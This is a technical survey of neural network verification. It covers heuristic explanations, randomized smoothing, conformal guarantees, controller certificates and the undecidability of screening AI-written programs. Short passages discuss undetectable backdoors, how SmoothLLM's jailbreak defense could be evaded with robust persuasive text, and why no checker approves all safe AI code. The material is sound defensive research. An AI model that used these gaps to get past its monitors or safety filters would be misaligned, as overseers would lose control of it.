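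ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which assumes that there is no pattern unless somebody has pointed one out. For example, we can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but we can estimate it by treating the digits as random. If somebody finds a pattern, the estimate changes. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the transformers that pick the largest number. It approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

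To compare explanations, Hilton adds up how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the behavior remains once we have it, both in bits. The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true":

- With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given "true" or "false", so the total is 256 bits.
- Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 · log₂(4/3), and the total is about 107 bits.
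- Noticing that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other costs 23 bits. The output must then be "true", so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

The last explanation is also a proof, but in general the best explanation need not be a proof. The number of bits depends on what one treats as random. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand, and it is unclear what the corresponding assumption should be for a real network.

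In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* describes it as learning more about a network's outputs than one could by running the network on random inputs. This matters most for rare failures, since a million random runs would probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests a method that calculates how statistics such as the average and the spread change from layer to layer. On networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, it reports that the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

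Trained networks are harder because somebody has to find the patterns that training creates. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial work on one with 432 did not succeed. An estimate for a language model also needs a mathematical description of the text people will enter, and nobody has one.

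Assuming a network has no hidden pattern is riskier if somebody may have planted one. Under cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain a backdoor that no efficient test reveals. Hilton expects that ARC will have to build its explanations during training, so that they can account for any such backdoor as it forms.

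## A large image classifier: guarantees with a stated chance of error

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs that a classifier has to sort into 1,000 classes. Networks that do this well are usually too large for exact verification, unless the property allows only tiny changes, such as to a single pixel. For changes to the whole image, researchers often use a weaker guarantee. They certify that the answer stays the same under every small change and, unlike with a heuristic estimate, prove that the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

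### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of this guarantee that later work builds on. *Randomized smoothing* turns any classifier into a new one that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common answer. The noise changes each color value by an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, where color values run from 0 to 1.

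Suppose the original classifier gives the majority answer on a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image closer than

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed number has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their color values. An attacker limited to a distance of 1 can change one value across its whole range, or 100 values by a tenth of the range each.

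An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. We can find that limit by supposing that the attacker also designs the original classifier, which may err on at most a share 1 − p of the copies of the unchanged image. The attacker would put those errors where the move makes copies more common. The further out a copy lies in the direction of the move, the more its likelihood grows, so the worst design puts all the errors beyond a flat boundary at right angles to that direction.

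If exactly a share 1 − p of the original cloud lies beyond the boundary, the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. If the attacker moves the cloud by less than that, its center and more than half of the copies stay on the correct side. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a classifier with this flat boundary would change its answer just beyond that distance.

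The argument uses no facts about the original classifier, so the bounds hold for any model architecture, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. The classifier may even be random, so rounding that varies from run to run inside the network is not the problem it was for exact verifiers. But the theorem assumes perfectly Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

### Estimating the vote

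Nobody can compute the majority probability of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program first runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the majority class. It then runs the network on 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that class. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because the program chose the class that was most common among them. A standard statistical formula turns the count into a lower bound on the probability. The chance that this bound is too high is at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. If the bound is not above ½, the program gives no certificate.

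The best possible result is that all n copies agree. If each copy agrees with probability p, this happens with probability pⁿ. Any p for which pⁿ is below α would make the result too unlikely, so the lower bound is

α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

The inverse normal function turns this into about 3.8, so the radius is about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can give for any image, even if the classifier gives the same answer to every image and its true radius is unlimited. A million copies would raise the maximum only to about 4.3σ, so in practice a larger radius requires more noise.

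The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an attacker may still be able to fool the original network with a tiny change. It also covers only one image at a time, so someone who certifies 10,000 images has to allow for up to ten wrong certificates on average.

Certifying an image took 110 seconds. For everyday predictions, the program can use 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds, and abstain if the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. An attacker can cause more abstentions by making a change inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to even.

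### Results on ImageNet

*Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that get both the right label and a certificate of at least that radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 with one classifier and 37% at radius 1 with another, measured on 500 images. Noise also lowers ordinary accuracy, which was 67% for the first classifier and 57% for the second.

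The original classifier has to recognize objects through heavy noise. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 color values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 194, a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. Networks trained only on clean pictures do badly on noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures.

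*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead cleans up each copy with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together serve as the original classifier.

The cleaned-up pictures differ slightly from real ones, which can mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that made this problem worse and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. They reached 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1, compared with 68% and 59% for the fine-tuned 2022 method. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the improvement is five or six pictures, and the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

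A fixed noise level forces a compromise, because low noise can't certify large radii and high noise lowers accuracy at small ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level depend on the image. The theorem then holds only if the level is the same for every nearby image, so they choose it with a second smoothed classifier and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their chances of error add up. They also formalized their proofs in Lean. On ImageNet, their method did better at most radii than an earlier one that also varies the noise, but at every radius they list, one of two fixed levels did better than theirs.

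In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once instead of on thousands of noisy copies. They approximate how noise would affect the output and draw samples from that approximation. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They offer a theoretical justification for the certificates, but because the samples come from the approximation, a certificate for the real network also depends on how accurate the approximation is. Standard smoothing doesn't have this dependence because it takes a vote among real noisy copies.

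Researchers can avoid the sampling error by designing the network so that its output can't change quickly. A network is *Lipschitz* with constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K·d. In a two-class network that decides by the sign of a single score s, the answer can't change within a distance of |s|/K from the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a certificate takes only one run of the network if K is known. Nearly every standard network without attention layers has such a constant, but the bound on it is often too large to be useful.

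*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks built entirely from steps that never increase distances, such as rotations and absolute values, so K is 1. With 2 billion parameters, one network reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of about 0.14, and another, trained separately, reached 22.4% at radius 1.

The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet. Every method except the last allows a 0.1% chance of error per image.

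| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Sun and colleagues, best fixed noise | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% | not given |
| Sun and colleagues, noise chosen per image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues, no sampling | not given | 22.4% | not given | not given |

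Cohen and colleagues list their 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 under σ = 0.5, but the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.9, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.

All these radii are small. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a whole picture, alters each color value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel usually changes it by much more than that, so the certificates don't cover a slightly different camera angle.

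### What ordinary testing can establish

The calculation for unanimous copies also works for plain testing. Suppose an engineer runs a system on 3,000 independent random inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it even smaller. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/n at that confidence level, so it takes about three billion trials to bound the rate at one in a billion.

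This *zero-failure bound* applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If all the test photographs were taken in daylight, the bound doesn't cover photographs taken at night. It also doesn't cover inputs that an attacker picks, since the attacker can search for the rare failures that random testing missed.

Randomized smoothing uses the same statistics, but its guarantee holds against attackers because the defender draws the noise. The attacker controls only the change to the image, and the theorem covers every change within the radius.

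### Conformal guarantees in verification tools

Some verification tools now use *conformal inference*, which derives a guarantee by sorting random samples, as *PCA-DDReach* (2025) explains. Suppose you run a network on 999 random inputs and record each output's error, meaning its distance from a prediction. If you draw one more input in the same way, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is the largest is 1 in 1,000, whatever the network computes.

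*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes the simplest version of the method, which uses two sets of random inputs to build a box that should contain the network's output for a new input. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool with a more refined version. The tool trains a simpler model to imitate the network, uses conformal inference to bound the imitation's error, and builds a set of possible outputs from the model and the error bound. If no output in the set violates the specification, the tool returns *unsat*.

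They tried this on three properties of TinyYOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures. The tool returned *unsat* for all three, in about two minutes each. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way give an output inside the set. The remaining inputs may give outputs outside it, and an attacker would look for a violation among them.

This took 9,230 calibration samples per property. For one fixed property, plain testing gives the same guarantee with fewer samples. If 6,905 random inputs produce no violation, then with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.1% of inputs violate the property. The set of outputs is more useful when further steps need to be analyzed, because the tool can pass it on to them.

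An *unsat* answer from this method looks the same as one that comes with a proof. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool's entry in the 2025 verification competition already included a conformal method. Users must know which method produced an answer to tell what it guarantees.

### Statistical certificates for language models

Text is harder to smooth than images because one can't add Gaussian noise to a sentence. SmoothLLM, a defense against prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training, changes random characters instead. It makes several altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and follows the majority of the responses. It targets attacks that add a string of characters to a harmful request, since such strings often stop working after a few changes.

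The original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumed that an attack always fails once at least k of its added characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes instead that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and estimates ε from test data. It also assumes that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to them while the defense is running.

These assumptions make the certificate much weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier and cover every attack within the radius. The SmoothLLM certificate holds only if new attacks are as fragile as those in the test data. An attacker could violate that condition with a persuasive paragraph in ordinary English that still works with a few typos.

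*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the image method to models that take both pictures and text. The theorem needs a fixed list of possible answers, so a program sorts each response into a category, such as harmful or harmless, or one of a robot's possible commands. The vote is then among categories, so it doesn't matter if the model words its response differently each time. But the certificate covers only the category the program assigns, so a harmful response that the program labels harmless counts as harmless in the vote.

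## A learned controller: proving safety for unlimited time

The certificates for image classifiers each cover a single decision, but a controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine and chooses an action. A network that steers a car ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even a failure rate of 0.1% per decision would mean about 36 failures an hour. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of a cruise control system must not depend on how long the trip is. A proof therefore has to cover runs of any length, which an invariant makes possible.

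### Checking one step

Suppose a single number x describes the state of a machine, such as a car's distance from the center of its lane, and x must stay between −1 and 1. At each step, a network reads x and chooses a correction u. The next state is

x/2 + u

Suppose also that a network verifier, like those for the aircraft networks, has proved that u stays within 0.4 of zero whenever x is in the interval from −1 to 1. Then x/2 is at most 0.5 from zero, so the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 from zero. That is still inside the interval, so the same argument applies to every later step, and if x starts in the interval, it never leaves.

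The argument doesn't work for every interval. If x is between −0.7 and 0.7, the bound on the next state is 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75, which is outside the interval. The network may still keep x within 0.7 of zero, but proving this would require a tighter bound on u.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

With several state variables, an invariant region can have a complicated shape, so engineers describe it with a function. A *barrier function* B gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

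- B is zero or less in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or less now, it is zero or less after the next step.

A run that starts where B is at or below zero can therefore never reach an unsafe state. In the example, B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier function.

A drone that wobbles forever without hitting anything also satisfies a barrier function. To prove that it settles at a goal, engineers use a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares it to stored energy. A common version of the condition requires V to shrink by at least a fixed share κ at every step:

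V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state)

In the example, suppose the verifier proves that |u| is at most 0.4|x|. Then V(x) = |x| shrinks by at least 10% per step, and after 44 steps it is less than 1% of its starting value. Proving only that u is within 0.4 of zero wouldn't guarantee this, since a network that always outputs 0.4 would push x toward 0.8.

Either function is a finite object that proves a claim about unlimited time, but finding one is difficult. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperlyve* that no method works for all nonlinear systems. Engineers often build Lyapunov functions by hand from the physics, but the usual formulas can fail even for simple systems. For example, if x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₂, every run approaches zero, yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system. Researchers therefore train neural networks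 to serve as the function.

### A learner and a verifier

The training usually runs in a loop. A learner trains a candidate function on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the function breaks one of the conditions. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and retrains the function. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the function is a valid certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the same loop for barrier functions.

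Yarbrough and colleagues illustrate one round of this loop on the system above. Their candidate was a network with eight ReLU units, which divided a square region into 16 pieces according to which units were on. The candidate is linear within each piece, so its lowest value is at a corner, and checking the corners shows whether it is positive. Its slope is constant there, so the verifier can check the decrease by bounding only the system's equations. The verifier found violations in ten of the 16 pieces and returned a counterexample from each to the learner.

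As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the source of the certificate, only the program that checks it. The source can be a language model instead of a training program, as in *LLM2Cert* (2026), where a general-purpose logic solver or Lean checks the certificates the model proposes.

The loop may fail to find a proof even if the controller is safe. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a candidate is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so this step can also be slow.

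People must also specify correctly what the verifier checks. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports a mistake in an earlier system that was meant to check an aircraft model with six state variables. The system was allowed to skip a state only if all six variables were within 0.1 of zero, but its code skipped every state in which at least one was. This left almost half of the region, by volume, unchecked. The developers fixed the mistake, but Yang and colleagues found that the corrected version could not finish training a controller for this aircraft.

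### A drone that returns to hovering

Yang and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. In one of their harder examples, a four-rotor drone (quadrotor) must return to hovering at a fixed point. Their model allows it to move only in a vertical plane, which leaves six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and three for their rates of change. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of eight units. The Lyapunov function is a quadratic formula that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere whatever numbers the training chooses, so the verifier only has to check that it decreases.

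The search covers a box of states in which the drone is up to 0.75 meters from the goal in each direction, tilts by up to 90 degrees and moves at up to 4 meters per second in each direction. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in such a box, although the controller may be unable to recover from some of its corners. When Yang and colleagues tried this, they could always find counterexamples. Their own method sets a threshold ρ and requires every state in the box to meet at least one of two conditions:

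- V is at least ρ.
- V shrinks by the required share in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

The certified region consists of the states in the box where V is below ρ. If a run is in this region, the second condition must hold, so the next state is in the box and has a lower V. The run therefore never leaves the region, and it converges to the goal.

In their example, a point in a square moves a tenth of the way to the center at each step, and V is the point's squared distance from the center. The new condition certifies the whole square, while the earlier methods certify only the largest circle that fits inside it, which is 79% of its area.

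During training, a fast search looks for counterexamples by starting from random states and following the slope of the violation uphill. It can miss some, so it can't prove safety, but it finds enough for training. The slow verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs only after training and took 1.1 hours for the quadrotor.

In a harder version, the drone has to hold a constant height using only six distance readings from a laser scanner. A second network estimates the drone's state from these readings. The proof has to cover errors in the estimates too, so it has eight variables, four for the state and four for the errors. Verification took 8.9 hours, and the box was much smaller, with the height within 10 centimeters of the target and the tilt within 36 degrees.

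In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) obtained much larger regions but could not verify all of them. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, their region had more than 330 times the volume of the previous best, and verifying it took 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, they found a region about 150,000 times larger than before and found no counterexamples in it, but they could not prove that the drone returns to hovering.

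They did prove, in 58 hours, that the drone never leaves the region where V is at most 0.2. They only had to check a thin layer just outside it, where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. Their model treats time as continuous, so the drone can't jump across the layer, and it can't pass through if V decreases everywhere there. This is a barrier proof, so it doesn't show whether the drone ever settles.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reports more than a million simulated runs of a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions and has 12 state variables. All of the runs converged. By the zero-failure bound, at most about three in a million random starts fail, with 95% confidence, but the paper's search still found states that violate the Lyapunov condition. The paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

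### Starting from a proof about the physics

Teuber and colleagues start from a safety proof that people have already found, so they don't need to train a certificate. In their cruise control example, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed. If the first car is closing in at speed v and can brake at rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop closing in. Under full braking, the gap and this required distance shrink by the same amount, so the condition that the gap is larger is an invariant.

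Their proof allows a range of actions. The car may always brake fully, and it may choose another acceleration if it will still have enough room at the next decision. A network can pick any permitted action, such as the most comfortable one. The verifier has to check only that the network picks a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the existing proof applies to the network for a trip of any length. For cruise control, the tool proved this or listed the violations in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the settings.

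They also applied the method to networks for a vertical collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They examined eight possible previous advisories, with the intruder in level flight. The network's advice was safe for unlimited time after two of them, "do not climb" and "do not descend", and unsafe after the other six. In one counterexample, the network advised a climb and then reversed that advice, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The analysis excludes the advisory "clear of conflict", so the two proofs don't cover cases where the network should have issued a warning but didn't.

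### Following every run for a fixed time

If nobody has found an invariant, a verifier can still prove safety for a limited time with *reachability analysis*. It starts with the set of possible starting states, computes a set that contains every state the machine can be in one step later, and repeats this from each new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the period covered. If one of the sets also fits entirely inside an earlier one, all later states lie within sets already checked, so the proof extends to unlimited time.

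In practice, the sets are often too large for this, because each one includes some states that the machine can't reach, and the next step starts from all of them. Suppose the next state is x + u and the network always outputs u = −x/2, so x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, u is between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that tracks only intervals adds these ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, its interval runs from about −58 to 58, while the true x is within 0.001 of zero.

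Better tools keep track of how u depends on x, which slows this growth. They can also split the starting set into smaller pieces and follow each separately, but with four variables, cutting each range into ten parts already gives 10,000 pieces.

An annual competition tests such tools on systems with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 systems. The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 units, and not every tool attempted every system. The table shows seven of the systems.

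| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Three proofs; immrax refuted a variant |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Two proofs; JuliaReach undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | Two proofs; JuliaReach failed |
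| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | One proof, for fewer starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

For the cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set by volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so CORA has to analyze 500 decisions, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that errors build up from one decision to the next.

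In the docking problem, the spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs looked stable, but the sets that CORA computed grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit. The problem also leaves very little room for error, since the fastest spacecraft at the closest starting point is less than 2% below the limit. JuliaReach's developers obtained a proof after halving the range of starting speeds.

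The systems were the same as in 2025, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools. The returning tools solved essentially the same problems in both years, although JuliaReach became faster.

How a controller is trained can affect verification time more than the choice of tool. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the robot's standard controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

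### When the machine differs from the model

Each of these proofs is about equations that model a machine, and small differences in the equations can reverse the result. In the pendulum problem, the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it works. The developers of immrax instead assumed that the controller reacts continuously, and their tool found a violation. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

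The competition also includes a vertical collision-avoidance system whose advisories the pilot can follow more or less sharply. For one starting rate of descent, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chooses the middle option, but found a collision course if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

Sometimes the model is itself a trained network. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems in the network verification competition where the task is to prove that a quadrotor is stable, using a small ReLU network that approximates the equations of flight instead of the equations themselves. This suits the verification tools, but the proof is certain to hold for the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between them and the network.

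In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested verified controllers on a small real racing car that steers through a hallway using a laser scanner. They trained 12 controllers that each used 21 laser readings. For seven of them, they used a tool to prove that the modeled car would stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls for seven seconds. They then drove the real car ten times with each controller, first with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and then with them uncovered.

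| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five unverified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The verified controllers did no better than the others when the reflective surfaces were covered, and one of them crashed in all ten runs when the surfaces were uncovered. When a laser ray hit a reflective surface, the scanner registered open space where there was a wall, and the model didn't account for this error. The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting a few readings, but they could not train a controller that handled the missing readings.

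One way to reduce this dependence is to add a *bounded disturbance* to the model and prove safety for every disturbance up to that size. In the first example, the next state becomes x/2 + u + w, where w is any number within 0.1 of zero. The bound is then 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so x still never leaves the interval, but the proof would fail if w could be even slightly larger. Rounding errors in the controller can count as part of w.

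Teuber and colleagues did this for an airship in the wind. Their controller performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. A proof also depends on how the disturbance is modeled. One of the competition's problems adds a small error to a car's acceleration, and JuliaReach treats this error as unknown but constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that changes during the run.

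A wall missing from the readings is too large an error for this approach, because few controllers could be safe with readings that are off by several meters. Engineers can instead check the machine while it runs. For a car on a straight highway, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes how to verify the network in advance or run it unverified while a simple program checks each action against the proved rules. If the network outputs a forbidden action, the program can brake instead.

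A similar program can check the physical model by comparing each new state with the range that the model predicts, and switch to a fallback if the two disagree. It detects a discrepancy only after it has occurred, so the fallback has to be safe from that point on. Proving this also requires assumptions, such as that the brakes work. The program also depends on the sensors. In the hallway, it might detect that a wall one meter away had disappeared from the sensor readings within a tenth of a second, but if the reflection was there from the start, it would need a second sensor to detect the error.

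## Screening programs written by an AI: why no checker can clear every safe one

Researchers had to find a separate proof for each of these controllers, and some of the proofs took days of computing. An AI system that writes code can produce new programs every minute, and somebody has to decide whether each one may run. Pérez-Acle proves, using an argument that goes back to Turing, that no checker can read the code and approve every safe program without approving any unsafe ones.

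### Three rules for submitted programs

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that submits programs in a general-purpose language, with no limit on their time or memory. The checker may read the code and run it for as long as it likes. It applies one of three rules:

- *Safety*: the program never performs a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.
- *Confidentiality*: the program receives a secret, either 0 or 1, and publishes the same list of values in both cases. Only the values and their order count, not their timing.
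- *Response*: the program eventually answers every customer.

Each verdict needs a certificate, which can be anything finite, from a step count to a formal proof. A *rulebook* is a fixed method for checking certificates that always finishes. Separate rulebooks might certify programs that keep a rule and programs that break it. A rulebook is sound if it never certifies a program wrongly.

If a sound rulebook had a valid certificate for every program that keeps a rule, a search through all possible certificates would eventually confirm that any such program keeps it. A sound rulebook can therefore cover all of these programs only if keeping the rule is a confirmable property.

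### The halting problem

A program *halts* on an input if it eventually stops. Suppose somebody had written a program D that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program halts on that input. We could then write a program G that takes the code of a program p and does two things:

1. It runs D to find out whether p halts when p receives its own code as input.
2. If D answers "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If D answers "runs forever", G stops.

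When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if D outputs "halts" and stops if D outputs "runs forever". D is wrong in both cases, so no such D exists.

If a program halts, we can confirm that by running it and waiting. If we could also confirm every case in which a program runs forever, we could decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So a sound rulebook may certify many programs that run forever, but it can't certify all of them.

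### Hiding a halting question in another program

Let M be any program together with its input. Pérez-Acle builds M into five other programs, each of which runs M without letting it affect anything outside that program.

| Rule | What the program does | If M runs forever | If M halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Runs M, then opens the safe | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Confidentiality | Runs M, then publishes the secret | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
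| Confidentiality | If the secret is 0, publishes 0 at once; if it is 1, runs M first and then publishes 0 | Breaks the rule | Keeps it |
| Response | For customer number n, runs M for n steps and answers unless M has halted by then | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Response | Runs M, then answers | Breaks the rule | Keeps it |

In every row, a certificate for the verdict in the third column would also certify that M runs forever. A sound rulebook that covered all programs with that verdict would therefore certify every program that runs forever, which is impossible.

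The first row shows that no sound rulebook can certify every safe program. Certifying that a program is unsafe is easier. The certificate is the number of steps after which the program opens the safe, and the checker verifies it by running the program for that many steps.

For confidentiality and response, the third column contains both verdicts, so neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. For confidentiality, if one of the two published lists is shorter than the other, its next value may be late or may never come. For response, a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later or may never get one.

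Pérez-Acle also identifies the rules about visible behavior that allow a certificate for every program that keeps them. For each such program, a finite record of what it did on finitely many inputs must be enough to show that it keeps the rule, whatever it does later. An algorithm must also be able to list all such records.

When a rule permits some programs and forbids others, a quick way to find the side that can't be confirmed is to see where the rule puts a program that never does anything visible. No checker can confirm every program on that side, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require something a program visibly does. For example, one run can confirm that a program publishes a signed statement before it does anything else, but no run can confirm that it never acts without permission.

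### A program that tests Goldbach's conjecture

M can be simple. Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle still listed as open in November 2026, is that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. A short, readable program could go through 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds a number that isn't such a sum. That program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

People have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so no feasible test run will make this program open the safe. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, and it passed every time. A similar program, which tested the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

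According to Pérez-Acle, the Collatz conjecture would serve just as well, but the obvious program for it doesn't work. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. A counterexample could be a number whose sequence grows forever. A program that follows the sequence would never detect this, so it could be safe even though the conjecture is false.

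The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form that a program can test number by number. Suppose a program searches for an exception and opens a safe only if it finds one. Until 2026, nobody could certify that this program would never open the safe. The proof Alpöge found with Claude now makes this possible, though the certificate would be extremely long.

### A safe program that each rulebook misses

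Given any sound rulebook for safety, Pérez-Acle can construct a safe program that it doesn't certify. Call the program q. It contains a copy of the rulebook and goes through all possible certificates, looking for one that certifies q itself as safe. If it finds one, it opens the safe. (A program can work with its own complete code by a standard construction.)

If the rulebook certified q, then q would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies q. With no certificate to find, q searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is a safe program.

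The missed program, q, is only a constant number of bits longer than the rulebook's code. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple rulebooks, such as one that approves any program whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. The rulebooks were 64 to 409 characters long, and each q was about 940 characters longer than its rulebook. None of the rulebooks certified its q, and no q opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

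Anyone who trusts the rulebook can follow this argument, conclude that q is safe and add it to the list of approved programs. But the extended rulebook misses another safe program, constructed in the same way. Every sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them all would make it complete.

### What a time limit changes

Real systems usually stop a program after some time. If the limit is T steps, the checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. Pérez-Acle asks whether a checker could always find the right answer faster by reading the code.

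Suppose a checker must decide whether programs limited to T steps ever open a safe. For any such checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the checker approves and does nothing if it refuses. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, the checker's answer is wrong. A checker that is always correct therefore needs about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor. The program is short, since its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

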